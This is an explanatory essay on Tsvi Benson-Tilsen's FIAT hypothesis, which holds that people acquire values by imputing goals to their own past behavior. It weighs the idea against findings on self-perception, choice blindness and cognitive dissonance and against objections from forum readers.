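# Benson-Tilsen's "Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?"

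## The hypothesis and the process it describes

The FIAT hypothesis is a proposal about how people acquire their values, which here include tastes, life goals, cravings, moral principles, and the sense that one thing matters more than another. A newborn has few of these and an adult has many, so something must produce them. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher who posts online as tsvibt, suggested that people look back at their own behavior, treat it as the work of a coherent agent, work out what that agent would have wanted, and then start wanting it. FIAT stands for "Fictitious Imputed Adopted Telos". *Telos* is Greek for an end or goal, and the Latin word *fiat* means "may it happen".

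Benson-Tilsen finished the essay on 1 November 2022 and cross-posted it to the discussion forum LessWrong on 5 March 2023. The same text is on the Alignment Forum, a related site for AI alignment research. A note at the top of the LessWrong copy describes the essay as closer to research notes than to exposition and says that only the version on his blog is sure to be current. He also thinks "hypothesis" may be a presumptuous word for the idea, because it is abstract and doesn't obviously predict anything that other accounts of behavior don't.

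### Coherence, and reading goals off behavior

A person is coherent to the degree that their actions work together toward the same ends without waste or conflict. Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay, *Counting-down vs. counting-up coherence* (2022), describes two ways to measure this. One counts down from an ideal agent that wastes nothing. Someone who pushes and pulls a door handle at the same time, or starts a job one day and undoes it the next, falls short of that ideal. The other measure counts up from a rock, which accomplishes nothing, by how much actions achieve together. A farmer rotates crops, rearranges the irrigation, breaks up the soil and spreads fertilizer, and each action raises the yield. A building crew digs trenches, pours concrete and nails up studs, and together these steps produce a home, though most of the half-finished stages are useless as one. The two measures converge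 because the better a mind's parts work together, the harder it is for an onlooker to find waste.

Coherence alone doesn't determine what a person should want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro about someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will spend a lot on taxis going in circles. Any consistent ranking of the three cities would stop the waste, and the argument gives no reason to choose one ranking over another.

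The reader also needs to understand inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earn more of it. IRL instead starts from observed behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. Suppose a commuter walks past two cafés every morning to reach a third. An observer might infer that the commuter likes that café's coffee or that the commuter likes the walk, and the route fits either explanation.

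### From push to goal

The process begins with what Benson-Tilsen calls built-in behavior-determiners, inborn features that push behavior in some direction without representing a goal. Pain and extreme heat make a baby turn away. An empty stomach makes it hungry, and hunger keeps it oriented toward food until the cues fade. A newborn's cry coordinates the diaphragm, throat, jaw and brow, presumably for a single reason. Newborns look at normal faces more than at scrambled ones. Walking depends on inborn generators of rhythm, which is easier to see in a newborn deer than in a human infant. To the extent that these features direct behavior, one could call them hard-coded values.

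Play and curiosity are borderline cases, because they prepare a child for many later tasks and so look like means to an end. Benson-Tilsen's intuition is that the child is playful and curious simply because evolution favored children who were. Play and curiosity may become more like subgoals as the child grows.

The next step is interpretation. Benson-Tilsen writes that one can interpret the person as asking what a coherent agent who behaved this way would have been trying to do. The person need not ask this consciously, and Benson-Tilsen allows that the process might involve a loose family of mechanisms rather than a single brain module. The answer is an *imputed goal*, which a person attributes to behavior because the behavior would make sense if an agent with that goal had produced it. The imputed goal may be fictitious, meaning that nothing in the person was pursuing it at the time, though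 it is hard to tell such a goal from a tacit one that was already steering behavior without the person having put it into words. Benson-Tilsen also leaves open how a person picks among several goals that fit the same behavior, and quotes his colleague Sam Eisenstat's remark that "interpretation needs a criterion".

The question also has to be asked about a manageable stretch of behavior. Benson-Tilsen speculates that people wonder about the meaning of life when they ask this question about everything at once and get no usable answer.

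The person then adopts the goal, and it begins to guide new action. An *adopted goal* affects more of what the person does than the push that prompted it did. Hunger stops when a person is full, but someone who has adopted the goal of having enough to eat will store food even when they aren't hungry. They will plan for the goal, spend resources on it, and notice when their other habits interfere with it.

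The new behavior then becomes material for another round. People first want money, for example, for what it buys, and they organize much of their lives around getting it. Someone who looks back on all that earning and saving could reasonably interpret it as the behavior of a person who wants money, and come to want money for its own sake. Benson-Tilsen offers this as one explanation of why some people pursue wealth or power without any use for it in mind, and he says there are probably many others, including trauma. He expects goals to become more coherent gradually over such rounds. A goal may later lose its priority, but it usually doesn't break up into scattered pushes again.

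Benson-Tilsen claims that adopting imputed goals is a major influence on what people do, but not the only one. Benson-Tilsen also lists inborn abilities such as breathing, values that people learn socially, goals that are useful for almost any purpose, and goals that people freely invent, as artists do.

### Fear of death

Benson-Tilsen's most ambitious example is the wish not to die. An infant doesn't have this wish, because it doesn't know what death is, but it is already averse to pain and to being alone. As it grows, it also comes to dislike illness, injury, getting lost, feeling trapped, losing possessions, being weak and being ignored.

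A coherent agent with all of these aversions would seem to be avoiding death, which is like an extreme version of each thing it avoids. The dead can do nothing, own nothing and help no one, and they are completely isolated. Each aversion gives some reason to infer an aversion to death, but the whole pattern gives a stronger reason than any one of them. The inference depends mostly on the pattern. A sudden and painless death is hardly an extreme case of pain, so a person who extrapolated from pain alone might end up wanting anesthesia rather than wanting to avoid death.

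Once the person adopts this goal, they avoid death as such. That can mean acting against the pushes that started the process. For example, someone who wants to live will accept a painful operation that a child would pull away from. Benson-Tilsen takes the example no further, but the process could repeat. The same person might notice their years of medical checkups and careful driving, conclude that they are someone who looks after their health, and take up running.

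The interpretation requires already having the concept of death, which a child gets largely from other people. Benson-Tilsen allows for this elsewhere in the essay, where he says that people redescribe their past behavior in new terms as their understanding grows. A new concept can make old behavior look as if it had been aimed at something all along. But a simpler explanation is that nearly every goal a person has will fail if the person dies, so anyone who can plan ahead has reason to avoid death without interpreting their past. The example therefore shows how the FIAT process could produce a fear of death, but gives little reason to think that the fear came about that way.

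### Goals imputed to other people

People can also impute goals to parents, leaders or a whole group and adopt those goals. Benson-Tilsen borrows an example from the psychologist Jordan Peterson's book *Maps of Meaning*. A toddler reaches up to a countertop to touch a fragile glass sculpture. Her mother grabs her hand and tells her never to touch it. According to Peterson, the girl learns that the sculpture is dangerous, at least when her mother is around, and that her mother values it more than her daughter's urge to explore.

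Peterson's passage describes only the imputing half. For the example to be a FIAT goal, the girl also has to come to prize the sculpture herself. A child may keep her hands off it while her mother watches only to avoid a scolding, but if she moves it back from the edge when nobody else is in the room, she has adopted the goal, or something close to it.

Rituals may do the same for a group. When a congregation reads the Torah aloud, a member can assume the reading has a purpose and conclude that the group values study, the Torah itself, or history. On the FIAT account, this conclusion about other people then becomes a value that the member holds personally. Benson-Tilsen extends the idea to God, as a goal-giver that people arrive at by imputing aims to their ancestors, leaders and society and extrapolating to the limit. He interprets the historical move from many gods to one as a gain in coherence,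 but concedes that quite a lot about God probably doesn't fit this account.

Benson-Tilsen's account of what happens between generations is more interesting. He thinks parents act from a jumble of motives, and a child who infers goals from their behavior will tend to infer a simpler set than the parents had, much as children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a regular one. He connects this with the fanaticism of children and converts, and with moral progress. It is a guess, but it explains why inherited values might be more orderly than the originals, which we wouldn't expect from plain copying.

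### The evolutionary argument

Benson-Tilsen bases the idea that people might have such a process on an argument about what genes can do. The argument starts from the observation that people pursue some abstract ends fairly consistently, such as avoiding death and saving food. These ends helped their ancestors survive, so natural selection presumably contributed to them.

The next premise is that genes cannot install such ends directly. Alex Turner defended a version of this at length in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Sensory signals arrive at the same places in everyone's nervous system, so genes could specify a circuit that takes input from the retina, detects cute faces and releases a reward. But each brain has to learn the concept of death, which probably doesn't form at a location that genes could anticipate, so they couldn't attach a fear to it. A contributor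 to the discussion around Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022) estimated that humans have some 25,000 genes and perhaps 100 trillion synapses. The same contributor suggested that describing the inborn reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and describing everything an adult likes might take millions or billions.

Miller's essay criticizes this view on the basis of behavior genetics, the study of how genes contribute to differences between people. But heritable values are less of a problem for FIAT than they may seem. If genes affect the strength of the inborn pushes, the goals people build from those pushes will vary with the genes too, even though no gene encodes a concept. There are also halfway cases, such as imprinting, in which a simple sensory cue is enough to attach a young bird to its mother without an inborn concept of a mother.

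The least controversial premise is that genes can supply crude pushes, and the inborn aversions and interests already described are the evidence for it. The remaining premise, that genes can also supply a general process for building goals out of those pushes, has the least support. To run this process, a brain must treat a stretch of behavior as the work of an agent with an aim, and "agent" and "aim" look about as abstract as "death". A defender could answer that people need this ability anyway to predict one another, so selection only had to extend it to the self.

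If all of this holds, a goal that makes sense of many pushes together should resemble whatever made selection favor them, because the pushes survived by tending to keep people alive and reproducing. The resemblance would be only partial, since few people set out to have as many descendants as possible. Benson-Tilsen compares evolution to someone building a ship in a bottle, who has to get the ship inside but can't insert it whole.

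The argument shows one way that crude inborn pushes can lead to abstract goals, but not that humans acquire their goals that way. There are other ways. Under shard theory, which *Is strong coherence anti-natural?* summarizes, values are rules of thumb learned from past rewards, and a person can acquire them without interpreting anything.

### Other descriptions of the same process

Benson-Tilsen redescribes the process in several ways, and some of them add to it.

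In the first he presents it as people making themselves coherent. Because their behavior was incoherent to start with, they are free to choose which coherent agent to become, as long as their past behavior makes sense as a less capable attempt at whatever they choose. The taxi passenger, for example, has six possible rankings of the three cities. Three of them make only one ride in the circle a mistake, and the other three make two rides mistakes. A passenger who wants to preserve as much of the past as possible can discard the latter three, but the past gives no reason to choose any one of the remaining rankings over the others.

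He also describes the process as IRL that people apply to themselves. They construct a reward that would have trained them to behave as they did, and then train themselves on it. Ordinary IRL doesn't change the person being observed, so an observer's wrong guess about the commuter's taste in coffee stays wrong. But if the commuter makes the same guess about themselves and adopts it, they start seeking out that coffee and the guess becomes true. One LessWrong reader summarized the resulting agent as one that mostly plans from its inferred goals, with inborn reflexes as overrides. Benson-Tilsen replied that the change could be much more partial. A person might correct some conflicts, use imputed goals to fill in what is undetermined, and leave the rest of their incoherent behavior unchanged.

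Another redescription draws on corrigibility, a term from AI alignment for an agent's willingness to let others correct or redirect it. People mostly show something like it toward themselves. Someone deep in a chess game will still get up to fetch a child from school, and won't sabotage the errand in order to keep playing. Each passing aim seems to defer to the purposes of the whole person, but on Benson-Tilsen's account no fully integrated set of purposes exists, so the deference is to a fiction, a loose collective that people treat as a single agent. He wonders whether constantly deferring to this fictional self might make it more real, which would give the FIAT process a source of momentum, but admits that he doesn't see how it would.

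More concretely, Benson-Tilsen suggests that the habit might come from a general human disposition to help, which parts of a mind may extend to one another. Helping requires guessing what the other party is after, and it's possible to guess even if the other party isn't after anything. He cites videos of toddlers helping adults unprompted but doesn't rely on them, since some of the toddlers' behavior looks more like play.

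## What psychological experiments show

The FIAT hypothesis includes two claims that experiments can test separately. The *inference claim* is that people work out their attitudes or goals from their own behavior. The *adoption claim* is that the inferred goal then guides new action. Psychologists have fairly good evidence for the inference claim for mild preferences and opinions, but much less for the adoption claim.

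### Self-perception and cognitive dissonance

Benson-Tilsen notes that his idea resembles self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s. According to Bem, people often learn what they like or believe by watching their own behavior, just as they learn it about others. This is very close to the inference claim. But Bem's theory is about how people come to describe themselves, while in FIAT the description becomes something they pursue.

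Bem offered his theory as an alternative to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. Dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict with each other or with what they have done, and Festinger held that people try to get rid of it. Suppose a student who opposes higher tuition fees writes an essay in favor of them. On Festinger's theory, the student feels uneasy and becomes less opposed to the fees to feel better. On Bem's theory, the student needn't feel uneasy. They see that they argued for higher fees and conclude that they can't be so strongly against them.

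The two theories make almost identical predictions, so psychologists have found it hard to choose between them. FIAT is closer to Bem's theory, since it doesn't require discomfort. FIAT could still be true if Festinger were right about some cases, but those cases wouldn't be evidence for it, because relief from discomfort would explain the change without any interpretation of past behavior.

### Small requests, moral licensing, snakes and sunk costs

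Benson-Tilsen's essay also cites the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. In Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser's classic experiments, householders were much more likely to put a big, ugly sign in their front yard if someone had earlier asked them to display a small sign with a similar message. Benson-Tilsen suggests that a person who has taken one step for a cause concludes that the cause is important to them. He thinks cults and terrorist organizations may recruit people this way, starting with small acts and escalating.

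This is relevant to the adoption claim because the big sign is a new and more demanding action, but an experimenter asked for it. A householder who had adopted the cause should also do things for it unasked, such as talking to the neighbors about it. The small sign also fits more than one goal. The householder could conclude "I care about this cause" or "I'm someone who helps when asked", and either would make the big sign more likely. The effect is compatible with FIAT, but it doesn't show which goal, if any, people imputed to themselves.

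Benson-Tilsen also cites a review by Elizabeth Mullen and Benoît Monin of *moral licensing*, in which people who have done something good feel freer to act against the same purpose afterward. For example, someone who gave to charity in the morning might walk past a collection tin in the afternoon with a clear conscience. This is consistent with the inference claim, because the donor may well have concluded that they are generous, and may feel entitled to keep their money for that reason. But it counts against at least a simple form of the adoption claim, because the conclusion led to less of the behavior. To predict anything here, FIAT needs a way to tell in advance when a past act will commit people to a goal and when it will excuse them from it.

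The snake and spider findings are weaker evidence. According to the developmental psychologists Vanessa LoBue and Karen Adolph, infants take a special interest in snakes and spiders but aren't clearly afraid of them. Many adults are, including perhaps 40% for snakes, according to Benson-Tilsen. He suggests that children notice how much attention they pay to these animals, decide that the animals must be important, and guess that this is because they are dangerous. He immediately doubts this, asking why a child wouldn't conclude instead that snakes are good to eat. Infants are also especially interested in faces, but most people don't grow up to think of faces as threats. He also asks whether there is anything the hypothesis would not explain.

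The 40% figure makes this question harder to answer, because if nearly all infants have the interest in snakes, the hypothesis must also explain why most don't become afraid. Children learn from adults and stories that snakes are dangerous, and differences in what they hear could explain the fear without any inference from their own behavior.

The last example is sunk costs. People who have put money or effort into a project tend to keep investing after it has stopped being worthwhile. On the FIAT account, they take their own investment as a sign that the project matters and give the project more weight as a goal. Benson-Tilsen also offers a narrower explanation, that people are biased toward sticking with an existing plan because constantly starting and abandoning things is wasteful. He thinks both could be true.

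Someone can stick with a plan without coming to value what it aims at, though. Suppose someone keeps putting money into a failing restaurant. If they are only sticking with a plan, they should lose interest once the restaurant closes, but if they have come to value running a restaurant, they should want to open another one. Ordinary sunk-cost behavior fits both explanations because it consists of further payments into the same project.

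### How choosing affects liking

Other experiments, which Benson-Tilsen doesn't cite, test the inference claim more directly. In a standard free-choice experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades psychologists took this as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more.

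Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the ratings could spread apart even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose someone's liking for one painting is steady at 62 out of 100 and for another at 58, but one day they rate both at 60. They then choose the painting they like more. When they rate the two again, their answers will on average be closer to 62 and 58, so a gap appears. The experimenter could predict the gap's direction from the choice, but the choice didn't cause the gap. Chen and Risen tested this by having some participants rate paintings twice and choose only afterward. The ratings still spread apart in the direction of the later choice.

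Later researchers used this rate-rate-choose design as a control. Lee and Holyoak (2021) report in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations* that several studies have found that ratings spread significantly more when the choice comes between the two ratings than when it comes after both. So the statistical objection explains only part of the effect.

What remains may still not be the inference that FIAT depends on. In their own five experiments, Lee and Holyoak asked people to rate snack foods for pleasure and nutrition as well as overall value. All of these ratings shifted in favor of the chosen snack. But the same general pattern appeared when people did other tasks instead of choosing, such as judging how similar two snacks were. Thinking about the options seems to be enough to change how people value them.

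The timing of the shift also fits FIAT poorly. In *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice* (Lee and Holyoak, 2023), 178 people chose between pairs of snacks, and some of them rated both snacks on the screen before reporting which one they preferred. Their ratings had already spread apart by then. A larger spread went with faster, more confident choices, and part of the spread had faded by the final ratings, which came right after the choices. People can't have been interpreting a choice they hadn't yet reported, so at least some of the shift comes from the process of deciding. A defender of FIAT could say that people were interpreting their own leanings as they deliberated, but that would stretch the meaning of "past behavior" a long way.

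One way to remove deliberation is to have people choose blindly. Tali Sharot and colleagues told participants that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one anyway. The screen actually showed nonsense symbols. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destination they believed they had picked, and a follow-up study still found some of the changes three years later. This is the longest-lasting effect in these experiments, and it supports the inference claim well because no real preference guided the choice. But the effects are small, averaging about a quarter of a standard deviation across four studies that dealt with Chen and Risen's objection.

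### Choices that people never made

Choice-blindness experiments go further by making people believe they chose an option they had rejected. If their preferences then shift toward that option, the imputed preference is fictitious in much the same sense as a fictitious goal.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, and the participant explained why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a third of the switches, even counting those who said at the end that something had seemed strange. They then went through all the pairs again without tricks.

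When there had been no switch, people chose the same face the second time in 93% of cases. After an unnoticed switch, they did so in only 44%, so more often than not they chose the face they had originally rejected. They also rated that face higher when they saw the faces one at a time at the end. A second experiment tested whether this was just because they had looked at the rejected face for longer. Participants who held the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it, kept to their original choice 78% of the time, against about 62% for those who had been through the card trick. Believing they had chosen the face therefore had an effect beyond familiarity with it.

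Political opinions are somewhat closer to values than opinions of strangers' faces are. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on political opinions, with 140 and 232 people in Sweden. Participants marked on a scale how far they agreed with 12 policy statements, such as that the state should take over schools from municipalities. The software then secretly moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale, and the experimenter went over four answers with them, including those two. Half the participants only had to confirm each answer, and the other half also had to explain it.

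Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. When they answered the same questions again a few minutes later, they switched sides from their original answers in 73% of these cases in one experiment and 67% in the other. A week later, the figures were 41% and 47%. For unaltered answers, the figure never exceeded 17%.

These percentages somewhat exaggerate the effect, because people were more likely to accept an altered answer if they had been less confident of the original. In a fairer comparison, which also includes the altered answers that participants corrected, attitudes moved about 12 or 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes. After a week, about 5 points of that shift remained in one experiment and 7 in the other. That is still notable after a single false report, but much smaller than a reversal of opinion.

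Strandberg and colleagues emphasize the role of explanation. Among accepted answers, the shift after a week was about 20 points for people who had given reasons and 10 for people who had only confirmed the answer. This would fit FIAT, since giving reasons for an answer is a way of making sense of it. However, across all the altered answers, the two groups did not reliably differ. People who had to explain their answers corrected somewhat more of them, so those who still accepted altered answers may have been only the most persuadable. The shift was also no larger for people who talked longer.

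Some experiments test the adoption claim more closely by looking at further decisions. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign. Participants detected at most 22% of the changes, and 92% endorsed the resulting overall political score. Afterward, as many as 48% were willing to consider voting for the other coalition, whereas polls had found at most 10% of voters open to a swing. In Kusev (2022), *How false feedback influences decision-makers' risk preferences*, people who received false reports of their earlier risky decisions shifted their preferences toward those reports, and the shift influenced their next decisions. Both results go beyond self-description, but people who say they would consider switching may not vote that way. Hall and colleagues also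 told participants about the trick soon afterward, so we don't know how long the change would have lasted.

Recent work makes it less clear how many participants are really fooled. Johansson and colleagues had argued that participants who don't report a switch haven't noticed it, partly because their pupils, which widen with surprise, didn't widen. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), from researchers in Tübingen and Zurich, presents pupil and behavioral evidence that people can detect a switch without reporting it. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people report more mismatches when the experimenter seems less reliable. Some participants may therefore notice that something is wrong and defer to the experimenter. The later shifts are harder to explain by deference,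 especially the political ones, which persisted a week later on a paper questionnaire that mixed the old statements with new ones. But someone who went along with an answer out of politeness might also stick to it to be consistent, without having concluded anything about what they believe.

### Arguing against one's own view

The example of the student who writes in favor of higher fees comes from the *induced-compliance* experiment, for many years the standard test of cognitive dissonance. The experimenter instructs some people to argue for something they oppose, and asks others to do the same while stressing that they are free to refuse. The classic finding is that people who felt free to refuse change their minds more. In a 1983 version by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, with only ten people in each group, the difference was 2.4 standard deviations, which is implausibly large for social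 psychology.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated a modified version of that experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. In most of the laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising their own university's tuition fees. A control group wrote about other policies the university might consider.

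Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference. On a nine-point scale, students who could choose whether to write the arguments became 1.00 point more favorable to the policy, and students who were told to write them became 0.97 points more favorable. The control group also became 0.47 points more favorable, so writing the arguments accounts for a shift of roughly half a point. Students who had a choice and argued for the policy still rated it 2.6 out of 9 on average.

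This is a problem for Bem as well as for the usual version of dissonance theory. An observer would learn more about a student's opinions from an essay the student chose to write than from one they had to write. If students interpret their own behavior as an observer would, choice should have mattered. The students who were told to write the essay didn't feel entirely forced, since they rated their freedom to decline at 4.4 out of 9. But the others rated theirs at 6.5, and a difference of that size should have had some effect.

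Vaidis and colleagues consider self-perception an unlikely explanation for a different reason. Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and conflict than the control group. That isn't decisive, because among students who were free to refuse, those who felt more uncomfortable ended up less favorable to the policy, so discomfort doesn't seem to have driven the change. The simplest explanation may be that people who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for something find a few of them convincing. This doesn't require them to infer anything about themselves, and it could also apply to the people in Strandberg's experiments who gave reasons for answers that weren't theirs.

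In *When Replication Fails*, a reply to commentaries on the replication, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) wrote that many dissonance studies had too few participants to be reliable and that their concerns extended to the induced-compliance method as a whole. Older results of this kind therefore provide little support for FIAT, even where they seem to fit it.

### From ratings to life goals

Benson-Tilsen wants to explain why people devote years to a cause, a craft or a fortune, but the experiments mostly explain why someone marks a different point on a scale. Small shifts could add up over many rounds, as FIAT predicts, but most of the shift in political attitudes in Strandberg's first experiment was gone within a week. For shifts to accumulate, new behavior would have to renew them before they faded. Participants in these experiments got only one false report, but outside a laboratory that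 renewal could easily happen. For example, a person who decides that they like running can go for a run and get more evidence of it.

Strandberg and colleagues ask whether people could become more altruistic, fair or patriotic by adopting false beliefs about their own values, but leave the question for future work. They have some reason for caution. In research they cite, values changed only slowly, around major life events, or didn't change at all, and in one study people's party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades.

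The experiments also involve a different kind of inference. A participant who believes they chose a face only has to conclude that they like it. On Benson-Tilsen's account, the fear of death comes from combining many aversions into a goal that none of them contains. A closer test would mislead people about several unrelated choices that all fit one unstated aim. For example, an experimenter might convince someone that they had picked the quieter apartment, the smaller party and the solitary hobby, then check months later whether they had begun to seek solitude in ways that never came up in the experiment.

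## Rival explanations and readers' objections

Most behavior that FIAT could explain also has other explanations. Some compete with FIAT because they predict different behavior in some observable situation. Others only describe the same facts in different words. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a soap bubble, which can be described as wanting a small surface area or as following local laws of gas pressure and surface tension. Both descriptions are true in a way, though the first needs more qualification, and no experiment on bubbles would decide between them. He thinks FIAT has both kinds of alternative, and he isn't always sure which kind a given alternative is.

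### Signaling

People sometimes signal a value, acting as if they hold it so that others will think better of them. A student might collect for charity because classmates admire people who do. While the classmates are watching, the student behaves just like someone who has adopted the goal of helping. Benson-Tilsen therefore suggests looking at what people do unobserved. FIAT strongly predicts that the student will act on the value in private too, while signaling predicts this only weakly.

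Signaling still predicts a private donation to some extent, because the student can't be sure that nobody will find out. People may also signal to themselves, which could make it easier to signal to others later. So a private donation is only modest evidence for FIAT, but if the student lost all interest in the charity once alone, that would be strong evidence against it. The test also doesn't show where a value came from, since a student whose parents taught them to give would give in private as well.

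Signaling might also explain the stories people tell about their own lives. Suppose someone who has quit three jobs in two years describes this as a search for independence. On the FIAT account, they are finding a reason for what they did and will go on to act on it. But they may just want an answer ready for the next employer, since people whose actions seem senseless can look unreliable or even insane. Benson-Tilsen adds that a summary is easier to remember than the details and makes it clearer what is left to do. These benefits apply to a plan the person already had. If they had no plan, and the story now leads them to turn down a well-paid job under a strict boss, FIAT explains the refusal better.

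### Cached plans and raw copying

Benson-Tilsen also has a narrower explanation of sunk costs, which is that people rely on cached plans, stored plans they reuse without working them out again. He doesn't treat this as a clear rival to FIAT. Someone who imputed a goal to their past investments would have reason to invest further in the same thing, so a simple rule of continuing to invest would bring much the same benefit without any interpretation. Natural selection might have favored the rule for that reason, in which case Benson-Tilsen would call it a piecemeal version of FIAT.

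This is too generous to the hypothesis. If a rule that involves no imputed goal counts as partial FIAT, evidence for the rule can't count against FIAT, and it shouldn't count in its favor either. Benson-Tilsen mentions the pleasure people take in using a skill for no particular end, not even practice. A retired carpenter who planes scrap wood for fun is persistent, but nothing about this suggests a goal beyond the planing.

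Imitation is easier to separate from FIAT. Benson-Tilsen calls imitation "raw copying" when it doesn't lead to other, uncopied behavior toward the same end. Suppose a boy's father always checks the stove before leaving the house. If the boy is only copying, he will just check the stove, but if he has adopted the goal of preventing fires, he will also move a towel off the heater, which he has never seen his father do.

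Raw copying can also supply the material for FIAT. An apprentice repeats the master's movements without understanding them, then looks back at these movements, works out what they are for, and begins to vary them. Benson-Tilsen thinks this may happen when an apprentice makes a craft their own, or when a child who began by imitating speech starts to use language creatively. But an apprentice carpenter may just be learning about wood. Anyone who notices that a sharp blade cuts more cleanly has a reason to sharpen it, whatever they think of their own past behavior.

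Contradictory demands might provide another way to tell copying from imputing. In a *double bind*, a child faces demands that can't all be met, such as a mother who asks for affection and stiffens when she gets it. No coherent goal explains her behavior. Benson-Tilsen suggests that, beyond the practical difficulty, this might damage or shut down the child's ability to impute goals at all. A child who only copied wouldn't need the mother's behavior to make sense. Benson-Tilsen gives no evidence that double binds do this damage, but this is one of the few places where the essay suggests how imputing might fail.

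### Goals that were already there

If someone says their goal is to learn Spanish and then gets better at learning it, Benson-Tilsen doesn't count the improvement as FIAT, because they already had the goal. Cases involving tacit goals are harder to classify. Someone who keeps noticing old maps in shop windows might decide that maps matter to them and start studying cartography. On the FIAT account, they have adopted a new goal that would make sense of the noticing. But perhaps they already had a tacit goal involving maps and are now acting on it.

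Benson-Tilsen isn't sure whether the difference is one of fact or only of description. Choice-blindness experiments show that it can be a matter of fact, since the experimenters know that participants originally chose the other face. Nobody has such a record for a real interest in maps.

Another possibility is that people negotiate among their own drives. As they understand the world in new ways, they may acquire new drives, and to stay stable they would have to keep reaching new agreements between these and the old ones. Benson-Tilsen compares this to Andrew Critch's negotiable reinforcement learning, but with a growing number of parties. From outside, it would look a lot like FIAT because conflicting behavior would become more unified. However, the parties to a negotiation have real aims and try to keep them, while FIAT can impute a goal that no part of the person had before.

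### The search for a counterexample

One LessWrong reader commented that Jeff Hawkins had already proposed FIAT, under another name, in his book *On Intelligence*. In this reader's description, the cortex, the brain's outer layer, plans only by predicting. Reflexes from other parts of the brain produce the first behavior, the cortex builds a model of the self from it, and much of the time the person does what the model predicts. Such a system might keep predicting a baby's reflexes forever unless other parts of the brain react to the predictions and sometimes block or replace the predicted action.

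Benson-Tilsen replied that he didn't recall this theory from the first quarter of the book. He thought that FIAT leaves more room for agency, by which he meant building a coherent model of the world and planning far ahead, though he doubted that he could state the predictive view as its supporters would. The predictive version does have one advantage over FIAT, which doesn't explain how someone who concludes that they are the kind of person who wants something then starts to pursue it. If people act by carrying out predictions about themselves, no further step is needed.

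The same reader tried to derive a prediction from FIAT that would probably be false. If people get their goals by interpreting their past behavior, they shouldn't pursue goals that nothing in their past suggests. A counterexample would be an action that surprises the person who takes it but serves a goal that, in hindsight, they plausibly had. It would also have to be too complex to be a reflex, and something they hadn't seen others do.

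The reader considered courtship, which is complex and clearly aimed at something. Someone courting for the first time has no earlier courtships from which to infer a desire to court. But young people see that others court and seem to enjoy it, and may conclude that they want it too, so imitation explains courtship well. The reader also gave two tentative examples, homosexual intercourse in the 1800s and Christopher Thomas Knight, who went into the Maine woods as a young man and lived there alone for 27 years.

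Benson-Tilsen thought people might be able to infer the goal of courtship even the first time. Fairly simple instincts might make it pleasant to be near someone, so a person seeks them out, pays attention to them and tries to interest them. The combination suggests the goal of being together for a long time. He called this a pretty poor explanation as stated, since it doesn't account for why people don't fall in love with everyone they do a favor for. His essay also lists an interest in sex and pair-bonding among the usual effects of puberty. If that interest is inborn, courtship is a bad test for either side, because people may need very little interpretation to arrive at the goal.

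He accepted that cases like these could falsify FIAT. He would even count some that imitation explains fairly well, for example if there are also pressures against the behavior. He didn't say why the pressures matter, but presumably people are less likely to copy what others punish, so imitation becomes a weaker explanation.

Even so, his reply about courtship shows how easily a defender could explain away a counterexample. In hindsight, one can nearly always find some earlier inclination that points toward a later goal. Knight, for example, may have preferred his own company as a boy. A person's surprise at a new goal is also weak evidence against the theory, because people may impute goals to themselves without being aware of it. And since Benson-Tilsen allows that people make only part of their behavior coherent, a defender could say that anything that doesn't fit belongs to the other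 part. A fair test would record someone's inclinations and predict a goal from them before the goal appeared.

### Ordinary inference applied to values

Another reader thought that FIAT is a special case of how people are always looking for explanations that make sense of what they already know, which sometimes leads them to conclude that they have a certain goal. The reader was frustrated that people on LessWrong think "way too much in terms of goals", and gave an example of someone developing a moral value without adopting a goal in any natural sense.

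In the example, "you do this to me" seems a lot like "I do this to you" because people can easily imagine being in someone else's position. A person who believes that others shouldn't hit them therefore easily comes to believe that they shouldn't hit others. At first they reason this way without putting a rule into words. Later, perhaps because their child is misbehaving and doesn't follow the argument, they state the rule that you shouldn't treat others in ways you wouldn't like them to treat you.

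The rule then gains support because it explains other things the person already thought, such as that lying and stealing are bad, much as a scientific hypothesis gains support by explaining known facts. The person looks for problem cases and a more exact wording, and may end up with something like Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on maxims one could will to become universal laws. They may then look for deeper justifications and build a system around it.

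This is a believable account of how some moral principles arise, and Benson-Tilsen allows for it. At the end of his essay, he asks whether fairness that comes from having to cope with neighbors is clearly not a FIAT value, because people get it by treating themselves and others symmetrically. The reader's example begins with that kind of symmetry.

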